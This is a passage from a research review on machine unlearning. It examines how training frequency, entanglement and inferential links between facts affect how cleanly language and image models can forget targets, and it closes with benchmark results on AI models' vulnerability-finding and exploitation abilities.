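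| Training texts and target | Gradient ascent | Task-vector subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Separate texts, single facts removed | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Mixed passages, single facts removed | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Mixed passages, all facts about a person removed | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Passages with one fact per sentence, single facts removed | 0.61 | 0.64 |

When sentences blended several facts, gradient ascent removed the facts meant to be kept as fast as those meant to be forgotten. For the 2-billion-parameter model the area was 0.47, which means the facts meant to be kept disappeared slightly faster. The fictitious author profiles in TOFU were a partial exception, with an area of 0.58 under gradient ascent but only 0.50 under task-vector subtraction. Wu and colleagues relate the result to Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that, in image models, forget sets more entangled with the retain set were harder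 to remove.

A shared subject is not enough to cause this. The passages with one fact per sentence covered the same people and facts three times over, with the facts still side by side, yet unlearning was about as selective as when each fact had its own text. The advantage was smaller in a third model, with 4 billion parameters, where the area rose only from 0.54 to 0.58 with gradient ascent.

This matters for the hypothesis because the same amount of training produced quite different results. Frequency could still contribute indirectly, since facts about a famous person appear in more passages and alongside more other facts. But those passages also present each fact alongside different ones, which might help the model separate them. Wu and colleagues did not vary which facts appeared together. They also worked only with fine-tuned models, so we don't yet know whether facts learned in pretraining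 behave the same way.

### When connections make a fact easier to remove

If connections between facts protect them from unlearning, well-connected facts should survive it more often than isolated ones. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2026) found that whether they do depends on the unlearning method. They contrast this result with two 2026 papers, by Borisiuk and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, which they read as treating popularity or dense connection as an obstacle whatever the method.

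They built one network of characters, places and objects from the *Harry Potter* books and another of people and things mentioned in Wikipedia articles about US senators. Two items had a link if they appeared together in the source text. Each prompt then got a connection score:

$$\sum_{n}\mathrm{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\mathrm{hops}(n)}$$

The sum runs over the items named in the prompt, $\mathrm{freq}(n)$ is the number of times item $n$ appears, and $\mathrm{hops}(n)$ is the number of links between it and the nearest central figure. Naming a central figure once adds 1 to the score, and naming someone two links away adds about 0.72.

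They unlearned both subjects in four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, using two methods. WHP, which Eldan and Russinovich devised in 2023 to remove knowledge of *Harry Potter*, trains a model to give generic continuations in place of specific ones. The other method was gradient ascent with a KL penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities on retain texts close to the original model's. The table shows the range of correlations between a prompt's connection score and how often the model answered it with correct facts.

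| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with a KL penalty | −0.14 to −0.25 |

The sign flipped under gradient ascent for both subjects in all four models. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that a well-connected fact shares parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those parameters repeatedly. If so, entanglement makes a fact easier to remove when its neighbours are being removed too. That would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that removing everything about a person was more selective than removing single facts from mixed passages. A simpler possibility is that gradient ascent had more chances to act on central characters because they appear in more of the forget texts, which would be true even if they shared no parameters with anything else.

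The positive correlation after WHP may be weak evidence of resistance to unlearning, because WHP did not always remove much. In the 13-billion-parameter model, WHP reduced recall of facts about senators only from 55.5% to 50.6%, while gradient ascent reduced it to 29.4%. A model that has barely changed will show a weaker version of the original correlation.

Shah and colleagues tested whether connections caused the difference by rewriting prompts to name more or fewer items. Naming more items raised recall from 0.11 to 0.69 under WHP and lowered it from 0.13 to 0.04 under gradient ascent. Naming fewer lowered recall from 0.74 to 0.12 under WHP and raised it from 0.37 to 0.62 under gradient ascent. The researchers consider this their central evidence that unlearning acts on the structure of the knowledge.

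But rewriting a prompt changes its clues and does not change the stored knowledge. One prompt said that Hermione had cast a spell to protect her friends, and the new version named the spell, two friends and the battle. Another named four senators who had sponsored a climate bill, and the new version said only "several senators". The results show that the two methods produce models that respond differently to detailed prompts, but they do not test how connected a fact is in the network.

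Some of the results also conflict with a negative correlation between connection score and recall. Before the rewriting, recall under gradient ascent was higher for the high-scoring prompts (0.37) than for the low-scoring ones (0.13). Prompts that appealed to authority had the highest connection scores of any style, yet they increased recall under gradient ascent by 5 to 17 points in every model. The correlations are small, and one of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation. So there is reasonable evidence that connections do not always protect a fact, but only weak evidence that they make it easier to forget.

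### Popular and obscure people

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tested how popularity affects unlearning, using questions that never name the person. A typical question describes someone by one fact, such as having proposed the Hyperloop, and asks which of several other facts is also true of them. Qwen3-8B, the model tested, writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Maharjan and Liu could also check whether the reasoning named the person the model was supposed to have forgotten.

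They ranked people by page views, references and the length of their Wikipedia articles, and called the top tenth popular and the bottom tenth obscure. They then used NPO with a KL penalty to make the model unlearn examples from each group.

| Field | Popular: correct answers / reasoning names the person | Obscure: correct answers / reasoning names the person |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9% / 92.2% | 90.0% / 0% |
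| Sports | 79.0% / 74.0% | 60.0% / 0% |
| Entertainment | 36.6% / 76.7% | 62.5% / 0% |

Whether popular people were harder to remove depends on the measure. Popular people's names still appeared in the model's reasoning, while obscure people's names disappeared completely. But in two of the three fields, the model answered more questions correctly about the obscure people. Maharjan and Liu think the model links obscure people's attributes directly, without using their names. They consider this the more serious privacy risk because a filter that looks for names would miss it.

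The comparison is small. The figures for popular people in technology are identical to those for Elon Musk in the paper's main experiment, so the popular technology group seems to consist of him alone. Some correct answers about obscure people may be educated guesses. Maharjan and Liu also acknowledge that popularity on Wikipedia is only a stand-in for how often someone appeared in the training data.

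When Qwen3-8B was trained to forget Musk, a very well-known person, its direct recall of him collapsed almost at once, but its reasoning kept naming him until the model as a whole began to break down. In Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent removed his name from the reasoning but also cut accuracy on questions about related people from 100% to 48.4%. Without the same experiment on an obscure person, this damage could be due to the method and have little to do with Musk's fame.

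### Separating frequency from what comes with it

The experiments differ in which of the confounding factors they control.

| Experiment | Copies and wordings | Connections to other facts | Level before unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues, invented people | Rise together | Equal on average | Similar accuracy |
| Krishnan and colleagues, real facts | Rise together | Probably rise with frequency | Scores rescaled |
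| Wu and colleagues, wordings | Rise together | Equal on average | Scores rescaled |
| Wu and colleagues, mixed passages or one fact per sentence | Equal | Varied deliberately | Scores rescaled |
| Shah and colleagues | Not controlled | Measured from the prompt | Not matched |
| Maharjan and Liu | Not controlled | Probably rise with popularity | Only questions the model had answered correctly |

The experiments on invented facts are the most informative because the researchers chose which facts would be frequent, so fame, subject matter and type of question cannot explain the results. But none of these experiments separates how often a fact is repeated from how many ways it is worded, so the 20-point gap in the small models could come from varied wording alone. The *Hubble* models could help to separate the two because their training data includes both exact and paraphrased copies of biographies.

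Nor does similar accuracy mean that the facts started equally strong. Accuracy records only whether the right answer comes first, and a model can be 90% or 99.9% sure of it. Take the simplest possible case, where a single number $z$ decides between two answers and the probability of the right one is $\pi=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Gradient ascent on the loss lowers $z$ at a rate proportional to $1-\pi$, so it hardly moves while the model is very confident. The time it takes to bring the probability down from a starting value $z_0$ to one half is proportional to

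$$e^{z_0}+z_0-1$$

The removal time is about 10 for a fact that starts at 90% and about 1,005 for one that starts at 99.9%. Both facts would have scored 100% on accuracy, but the second takes nearly 100 times as long to remove. The optimisers researchers normally use narrow this difference by rescaling the gradient. If every step were the same size, the second fact would take only about three times as long.

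In this example, a single number holds each fact, so nothing is spread out or shared. A frequent fact can therefore take much longer to unlearn without being entangled with anything. To show entanglement, an experiment would have to match the facts' starting probabilities, or continue until the model had forgotten both facts equally well and then compare the damage.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to measure difficulty one text at a time. They add small random changes $\delta$ to all the weights and calculate how much the log-probability $P_t$ of each token changes relative to its original value:

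$$\mathrm{MRD}=\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\sum_t\frac{P_t(\theta)-P_t(\theta+\delta)}{P_t(\theta)}\right|$$

A low score means the text withstands the disturbance, which is taken as a sign that it will resist unlearning. In tests on a few texts, those with lower scores needed more updates to unlearn. Frequent texts from TOFU scored 0.25 on average and rare ones 0.64, which suggests that frequent texts are harder to remove.

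Feng and colleagues write that texts with a high initial probability are more resistant, but their figures show the reverse, with 0.77 for high-probability texts and 0.35 for low-probability ones. The formula may partly explain this. It divides by a log-probability, which is close to zero for tokens the model predicts with near certainty. It also sums the changes over all tokens without dividing by length, and their example of a frequent text is much shorter than their example of a rare one. Length could also account for some of the difference between frequent and rare texts.

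### Higher cost or impossibility

The experiments with unlearning curves come closest to measuring whether heavier training leads to more damage. Besides the areas, Wu and colleagues reported how well a model still knew the facts to keep at the point where its score on the facts to forget had fallen to 0.1. The scores are average probabilities of completing a fact correctly in an unfamiliar wording. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on the family facts:

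| Training texts | Gradient ascent, one text per fact | Task-vector subtraction, three texts per fact |
|---|---|---|
| One wording of everything | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Three wordings of facts to forget, one of the rest | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| One wording of facts to forget, three of the rest | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Three wordings of everything | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Training more heavily on the target increased the damage at equal forgetting, slightly under gradient ascent and more under task-vector subtraction. But the damage was also large in the first row, where the model was trained on one wording of everything. That model scored 0.47 on average before unlearning, so removing lightly trained facts erased at least half of its knowledge of the others. These methods therefore did not remove even lightly trained facts cleanly, and heavier training made the tradeoff worse.

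Adding a retain term to gradient ascent did not change this pattern. The same model's area was 0.636 with one wording of everything and 0.582 with three wordings of the target.

In their experiment on invented people, Krishnan and colleagues unlearned both groups with the same settings and stopped after a fixed number of passes. Their result shows that the same effort removes less of a frequent fact, but not what would have happened if they had continued or had unlearned the biographies as well as the questions. With the real facts, more of the frequent facts remained after a similar drop in general ability, so further unlearning would probably have done more damage, at least with those three loss functions.

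There is also reason to think the invented facts can be removed cleanly in principle. The researchers assigned employers and birthdays at random, so learning one person's details does not help a model predict anyone else's. A model retrained without the frequent group should therefore lose only the facts about those people, however often the original model had seen them. As with the recited passages that Huang and colleagues studied, weights that lack only the targeted information exist, but the unlearning methods failed to find them. The argument is weaker for real facts. A model trained without any text showing that Paris is the capital of France would also miss much of the information about French history, politics and travel. Nobody has trained such a model to find out how much.

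## Damage to abilities that depend on the target

Unlearning damages other abilities when it changes weights that those abilities also use. Suppose it changes the weights by $\delta$. The loss on retained data then changes by about

$$g_R^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_R\,\delta$$

where $g_R$ is the gradient of that loss and $H_R$ describes its curvature, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in each direction. In a trained model the gradient is close to zero, because training has already made most of the small changes that would reduce the loss. The damage therefore depends mainly on curvature. Moving the weights in a direction that few retained examples rely on costs little, while moving them equally far in a direction that many examples rely on costs a lot. A target is hard to remove cleanly if erasing it requires changes in those heavily used directions.

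### Entanglement between the data to forget and the data to keep

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed a way to measure how far a forget set $F$ and a retain set $R$ are mixed together inside a model. They called it the Entanglement Score, and later work calls it the Variance Entanglement Score (VES):

$$\mathrm{VES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\|\phi_i-\mu_R\|^2+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j\in F}\|\phi_j-\mu_F\|^2}{\frac12\left(\|\mu_R-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_F-\mu\|^2\right)}$$

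Here $\phi_i$ is the model's activation for example $i$ just before the final layer, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ are the mean activations of the two sets, and $\mu$ is the mean over all the data. The numerator measures how widely each set spreads around its own mean, and the denominator measures how far apart the means are. A high score means the two sets' activations largely overlap.

Zhao and colleagues tested the entanglement score on image classifiers, using forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement. They compared each unlearned model's accuracy with a retrained model's on the forget set, the retain set and new images, and combined the three differences into one number. Every method did worse when entanglement was high. Methods that teach the model a wrong label for each forgotten image did especially badly. The researchers suggest that a model trained to mislabel one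 image will also mislabel similar images that it should still recognise.

The range of entanglement was narrower than "low" and "high" suggest. If the forget set is small and has the same spread $s$ as the rest of the data, and their means are a distance $d$ apart, the entanglement score is about $4s^2/d^2$. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the low and high sets scored about 310 and 1,612, which correspond to distances of about 0.11 and 0.05 times the spread, so even the "low" set was thoroughly mixed with the rest. The forget sets also contained different images, so something other than entanglement may have made some sets harder to forget.

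The same paper reports that more memorised examples are harder to unlearn. Zhao and colleagues score an example's memorisation as the probability that a model classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. This score doesn't measure how heavily the model was trained on the example, so the finding is not direct support for the hypothesis about heavy training. An ordinary photograph of a frog scores near zero, because a model that has never seen it will still recognise the frog. Unlearning it is trivial, since the original model already behaves like one retrained without it. Unusual or mislabelled images score high. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds that models usually learn such examples late in training, after more updates.

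Repetition can even lower this score. If a dataset contains 100 copies of an image, removing one copy changes almost nothing. Only removing all of them would show how much the model relied on them. The result also did not hold for every method, since the two relabelling methods did better on highly memorised images.

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, applied the idea to language models. They found that texts closer to the retained data tended to be more memorised, and designed a method that gives those texts more weight during unlearning. When they added it to NPO with a retain term, forget quality rose from 0.09 to 0.79 when unlearning 5% of the TOFU authors, with little change in utility. Their method also stops the loss on forgotten texts from rising too far, so the improvement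 may not come from the weighting.

### Varying entanglement in the model itself

A cleaner test would keep the data and the unlearning method fixed and change only the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came close in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. The unlearning target was biology articles, about 3.7% of the text. Medicine, chemistry and earth science were the neighbouring subjects, and everything else was the retain set.

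All six models trained on the same articles but differed in how long they used Selective Gradient Masking, a technique that directs what a model learns from chosen texts into a few reserved components. One model never used it, one used it throughout, and the others used it for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training. VES and two other measures confirmed that longer use separated biology from the other subjects. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the models were closer to two clusters than to a smooth series.

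Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods that used no information about how the models had been trained. The first was a weighted form of gradient ascent that concentrates on tokens the model predicts confidently. The second, weight divergence regularisation, trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. The third was RMU. The researchers compared the damage at the point where each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

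| Method | Damage to retained articles, most entangled model compared with most separated | Damage to neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping error ranges | Same order, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear order |

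RMU did very little damage to any of the models, so its fourfold ratio compares tiny losses. The model that used the masking technique for 20% of training was also an exception to the pattern under RMU, because it did as well as the separated cluster.

This is the strongest evidence that entanglement makes unlearning more damaging. However, Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because altering the training procedure may have changed other properties of the models. One obvious candidate is where the models store biology knowledge, since the technique concentrates it in particular components as well as separating it from other subjects.

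In this experiment, biology was equally common in the training data of all six models, yet the damage from removing it varied fourfold under two methods. The amount of training on a subject therefore does not by itself determine how much damage its removal does. The experiment did not test whether more training on biology would have entangled it further.

### Deleting facts about well-connected entities

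Heavy training might also increase damage because a famous person or place appears in many facts, and deleting one fact could disturb the others. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Popularity*, tested this with 200 invented entities and 50 invented kinds of relation. They wrote each fact as a three-word sentence in the form "entity, relation, entity". Every entity and relation had five interchangeable names.

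The facts formed one of two networks. In the uniform network, every pair of entities was equally likely to have a link, so most entities had similar numbers of facts. In the more realistic network, a few entities had many links and most had few. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on each network until their accuracy on the facts reached about 99%. They then used ROME to redirect one fact to a special "deleted" entity and measured the change in accuracy over all the facts.

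| Network | Layers in the model | Correlation between an entity's links and the damage | Average loss of accuracy (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Uniform | 12 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Uniform | 24 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Realistic | 12 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Realistic | 24 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 1.13 |

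In the realistic network, deleting a fact about a well-connected entity clearly did more damage. The worst case was about one percentage point, which is too small to justify Takahashi and colleagues' description of the side effects as "catastrophic". They concede that the absolute effect is small, but argue that it would still matter in a real model because real models store so many facts. That assumes the percentage stays the same as the number of facts grows, which they did not test.

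The correlation could also arise because some entities have more facts that can break. ROME changes what the model looks up for a subject's name, so an edit to one fact may disturb others about the same subject. An edit could then break more facts about an entity with 50 facts than about one with five, even if each fact is no more fragile. In the uniform network, where entities have similar numbers of facts, this effect would produce a weaker correlation. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to report what share of each entity's own facts broke and how many facts about other entities broke with them.

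### What disappeared along with memorised text

Removing a whole class of knowledge can show which abilities use the same parts of the weights as that knowledge. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this for memorised text in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, using the link between loss curvature and shared use of weights.

Earlier research had found that the loss on a single memorised text is sharply curved, because a small change to the right weights stops the model from reciting it correctly. But each text depends on different directions in weight space. Suppose that changing the weights along one direction raises the loss by 1,000 units on one text in 100,000, and changing them along another raises it by 1 unit on half of all texts. The average increases are 0.01 and 0.5, so the average loss looks almost flat along the first direction, even though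 one text depends heavily on it, and much more curved along the second.

To estimate average curvature, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix $W$ that they studied, they recorded the activations $a$ going in and the gradients $g$ coming back. An approximation called K-FAC needs only two averages:

$$A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

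Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of $A$ and $\mu_j$ their eigenvalues, and let $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ be those of $G$. The matrix is then a sum of simple pieces,

$$W=\sum_{i,j}(u_i^\top W v_j)\,u_iv_j^\top$$

and the estimated curvature of each piece is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The edit keeps the most curved pieces until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets all the others to zero. Nobody has to tell it which texts to forget, although the researchers did use memorised texts to choose which layers to edit.

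They edited MLPs in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data, and kept 60% of the curvature. They compared this with BalancedSubnet, a method from Sakarvadia and colleagues that uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to switch off. The table gives the percentage of passages recited exactly, followed by accuracy on other tests.

| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
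|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Memorised historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| True-or-false logic | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Computer science questions | 26.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| Trivia, with the relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Trivia, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| School mathematics problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

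The edited model could still reason logically and find answers in a supplied text, but it got worse at recalling facts and worse still at arithmetic. In one problem about flocks of sheep, it wrote exactly the same reasoning as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

Huang and colleagues concluded that recitation is intertwined with general language ability. These results suggest that some abilities depend on it less than others, because an edit that stopped most recitation left reasoning almost intact. However, the edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8.

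It is less clear why arithmetic suffered, and Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate. The model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other texts use. The edit that damaged arithmetic removes rarely used directions in general. Suppressing the training passages did not require this damage, since BalancedSubnet suppressed nearly as many and mostly spared multi-step arithmetic. But BalancedSubnet left 60% of the quotations, which it had not been trained on, and the edited model often repeated the word "measure" over and over when given memorised text.

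Common facts were damaged less than rare ones, which goes against a simple reading of the hypothesis. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, changed by a few points at most, while the rarest relations, such as a company and its chief executive, lost 78% of their original accuracy. The frequency ranking is approximate because it was based on how regularly a different model represented each relation, which tends to follow frequency. Heavy training seems to place facts in directions that the rest of the data also uses, which protects them when someone removes other things.

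That protection could become a drawback when the common fact is the target. Removing the fact would require changing highly curved directions, which would raise the average loss more. Part of that increase would be the loss on the fact itself, which appears often in the data, and the rest would be damage to other abilities. Merullo and colleagues did not try to remove individual common facts, so the size of each part remains unknown.

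### Overlapping concepts in image generators

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that some damage is unavoidable in models that generate images from text prompts, whatever method a developer uses. They define a concept's region as the set of activations, at one layer, from prompts that produce a picture of the concept. They then slightly enlarge each region and define the entanglement coefficient $\kappa$ as the fraction of the target concept's region that other concepts' regions also cover.

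Their theorem rests on two main assumptions. The probability that a concept appears in the picture can change by at most $L$ times the change in the activations. And a robust erasure must move every activation in the target's region by at least some minimum distance. If a prompt that reliably produced a horse may now do so with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, the probability has fallen by about $1-\varepsilon$, so the activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Prompts for other concepts that fall in the same region must move too, which leads to a lower bound on the average movement $\gamma$ for everything else:

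$$\gamma\ \ge\ \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

If there is any overlap, perfect erasure and perfect preservation cannot both be possible.

The conclusion depends on those assumptions. Requiring every activation in the target's region to move, including those from donkey prompts, already assumes much of the damage. A picture also depends on other layers, so an edit could in principle treat horses and donkeys differently even where their activations at this layer are the same. $\kappa$ measures how much of the target's region is shared, while $\gamma$ averages over prompts for all other concepts. If donkey activations covered the whole horse region and no other concept's activations came near it, $\kappa$ would be 1, but activations from only a small share of the other prompts would have to move. The proof needs a further regularity assumption to rule out such cases.

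The experiments are informative even without the theorem. The researchers used 13 methods to erase five concepts (dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles) from Stable Diffusion v1.4. Indirect prompts described a typical setting, such as a jockey at a racetrack, without naming the target. The table shows averages for six of the methods.

| Method | Direct prompts that no longer show the target | Indirect prompts that still show it | Accuracy on related concepts, as a share of the original |
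|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

None of the 13 methods averaged both above 90% on erasure and above 80% on related concepts. Under STEREO, the most destructive method, damage rose with overlap ($\kappa$). Related concepts kept 32.0% of their original accuracy for castles ($\kappa=0.27$), 27.6% for cats (0.77), 14.7% for horses (0.81), 13.8% for bears (0.82) and 1.8% for dogs (0.89).

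Overlap explains only part of this, since STEREO removed two-thirds of the accuracy on concepts related to castles despite their low overlap. When the researchers added five more targets and averaged over four methods, related concepts kept 65.0% at the lowest overlap and 58.8% at the highest, a consistent but small decline. The overlap measure is also unstable. At an earlier step of image generation, its value for castles was 0.77 instead of 0.27. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues therefore rely on the ranking of concepts by overlap, which changed little.

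Some of the reported damage is correct removal, because the related concepts included subtypes of the target, such as puppies and labradors for dogs, and foals and mares for horses. A model that could no longer draw dogs but still drew labradors would not have forgotten dogs. The share of damage that is correct removal is probably largest for the concepts with the most overlap, because a subtype shares its parent's region. Donkeys and horses make a fairer comparison, since neither is a subtype of the other.

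### When retained facts imply the target

Facts can depend on one another in the same way, through their meaning. Suppose a model has forgotten that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, but still knows that Xavier Ross is her husband and Wyatt's father. Anyone can combine the two and recover the answer. (The rule ignores stepchildren.) Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call it deep unlearning when the remaining facts no longer imply the target. If $K$ is everything the model knew, $U$ is what it has forgotten and $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of rules, the target $k$ must satisfy

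$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,\ \mathcal{R})$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of all facts that follow from those that remain. There are often several minimal ways to achieve this. In the example, it is enough to remove either the marriage or the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father, along with the target.

They built a dataset of 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deducing one relationship from another. They fine-tuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on it, then made the models unlearn single facts. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the model has forgotten, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that it still knows.

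Gradient ascent could remove a target fact alone with little loss. But removing it properly could require removing more than ten facts, and no combination of model and method averaged at least 0.8 on both recall (the share of those facts removed) and accuracy on the other facts. When recall was at least 0.8, the best average accuracy was 0.77, so nearly a quarter of the other facts were lost even in the best case. Accuracy fell more on other family relationships than on birthplaces and jobs.

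This was a harsh test, because Wu, Yadav and colleagues trained the models to forget only the target, without specifying which other facts supported it. The supporting facts could disappear only as a side effect, and the side effects also damaged unrelated facts. The damage therefore reflects imprecise removal as well as the number of facts that had to be removed.

Facts about the real world imply one another less strictly. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that no longer states that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but retains the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. They question a model about related facts after unlearning, keep those it affirms with reasonable confidence, and ask a stronger model whether the target fact follows from them. By this test, ordinary evaluations overestimate how much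 a model has forgotten, and the target could be inferred even from related facts that the model affirmed with low confidence.

A model retrained without any statement that Mount Fuji is a volcano could also infer this from its crater. An unlearned model could therefore match the retrained one exactly and still fail this test.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, measured the damage caused by deliberately removing supporting facts. They tested knowledge of *Harry Potter* in Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. For each target, such as the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, they searched the model for chains of other facts that imply it. They then unlearned the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact they had found, or the targets with a minimum cut. A minimum cut is the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain, where a fact's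 weight is the model's confidence in it.

The forgetting score in the table measures how far the model's confidence fell in the weakest fact on each chain. The next column shows the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same, and the last shows accuracy on a reasoning test. Before unlearning, Qwen scored 0.90 on that test and Gemma scored 0.81.

| Model and method | Facts unlearned | Forgetting of supporting chains | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning |
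|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | Targets and all support | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | Targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain term | Targets only | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain term | Targets and all support | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain term | Targets and minimum cut | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

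Removing all the support broke the chains most thoroughly but did the most damage to nearby knowledge. The minimum cut did less damage and, in Gemma, left far more of the support in place. Removing all the support with plain gradient ascent reduced Gemma's scores for nearby facts and reasoning to zero. Its forgetting score was a perfect 1, but a model that has stopped answering properly will pass any test that measures only forgetting.

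Removing a heavily trained fact can cause collateral damage even when it shares no weights with other knowledge, because other facts the model has learned may imply it. The more text a model is trained on about a subject, the more chains of facts it is likely to learn that imply any one fact, and removal has to break all of them. If the model also has high confidence in every fact on a chain, even a minimum cut must remove a high-confidence fact. Wang, Niu and colleagues targeted the 100 facts with the most supporting chains and did not compare them with facts that had few, so they did not measure how quickly the damage grows with the amount a model has learned about a subject.

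## Skills that the main training objective rewards

A developer can write down a fact that a model should forget, but a skill such as hacking is harder to specify because much of it consists of other skills. Someone looking for a security flaw has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program does with its input, and write and test more code. Developers want their models to do all of this well, so they train them heavily on code in pretraining and on programming tasks with reinforcement learning.

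Heavy training on programming could prevent the clean removal of hacking in two ways. Hacking and programming may use the same weights, so that weakening one weakens the other. Or a model that has lost everything specific to hacking may still be able to work out how to hack from what it knows about programming. In the second case, however precisely the edit targets the weights, the developer can only suppress hacking or make the model worse at programming.

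### Hacking skill in a model not trained for it

Anthropic did not deliberately train its model Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. According to the company's *System Card* (2026), published with the model in July, any skill Opus 5 has at these tasks probably comes from general improvement. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Claude Mythos 5, which is better at hacking. It switched off its safeguards for these tests, so blocked requests should not have affected the scores.

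| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts with any success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: average milestones reached, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
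| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In OSS-Fuzz, the model gets about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects, with no hints, and must find a flaw and exploit it as far as possible. The Firefox test starts from known crashes in an old version of the browser, and ExploitBench starts from known flaws in Chrome's engine for running web code. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a long operation in a simulated network.

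Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but weaker at exploiting them. If so, training for coding may be enough to teach a model to find flaws but not to exploit them. But the two models could also have nearly tied on OSS-Fuzz because the last fifth of the targets are too hard for either. The Firefox test provides little evidence about finding flaws, because the model receives the crashes in advance and must take a first step towards an exploit to earn even a partial score.

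The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller gap. It gave an early version of Opus 5 three simulated networks to attack. Opus 5 completed the first in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. It reached step 22 of 23 on the second, which no model has completed. That was one step further than Mythos 5 got, though Opus 5 completed fewer steps on average. Opus 5 did not finish the third, a simulated industrial control system, but it completed more steps on average than Mythos 5. The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks.

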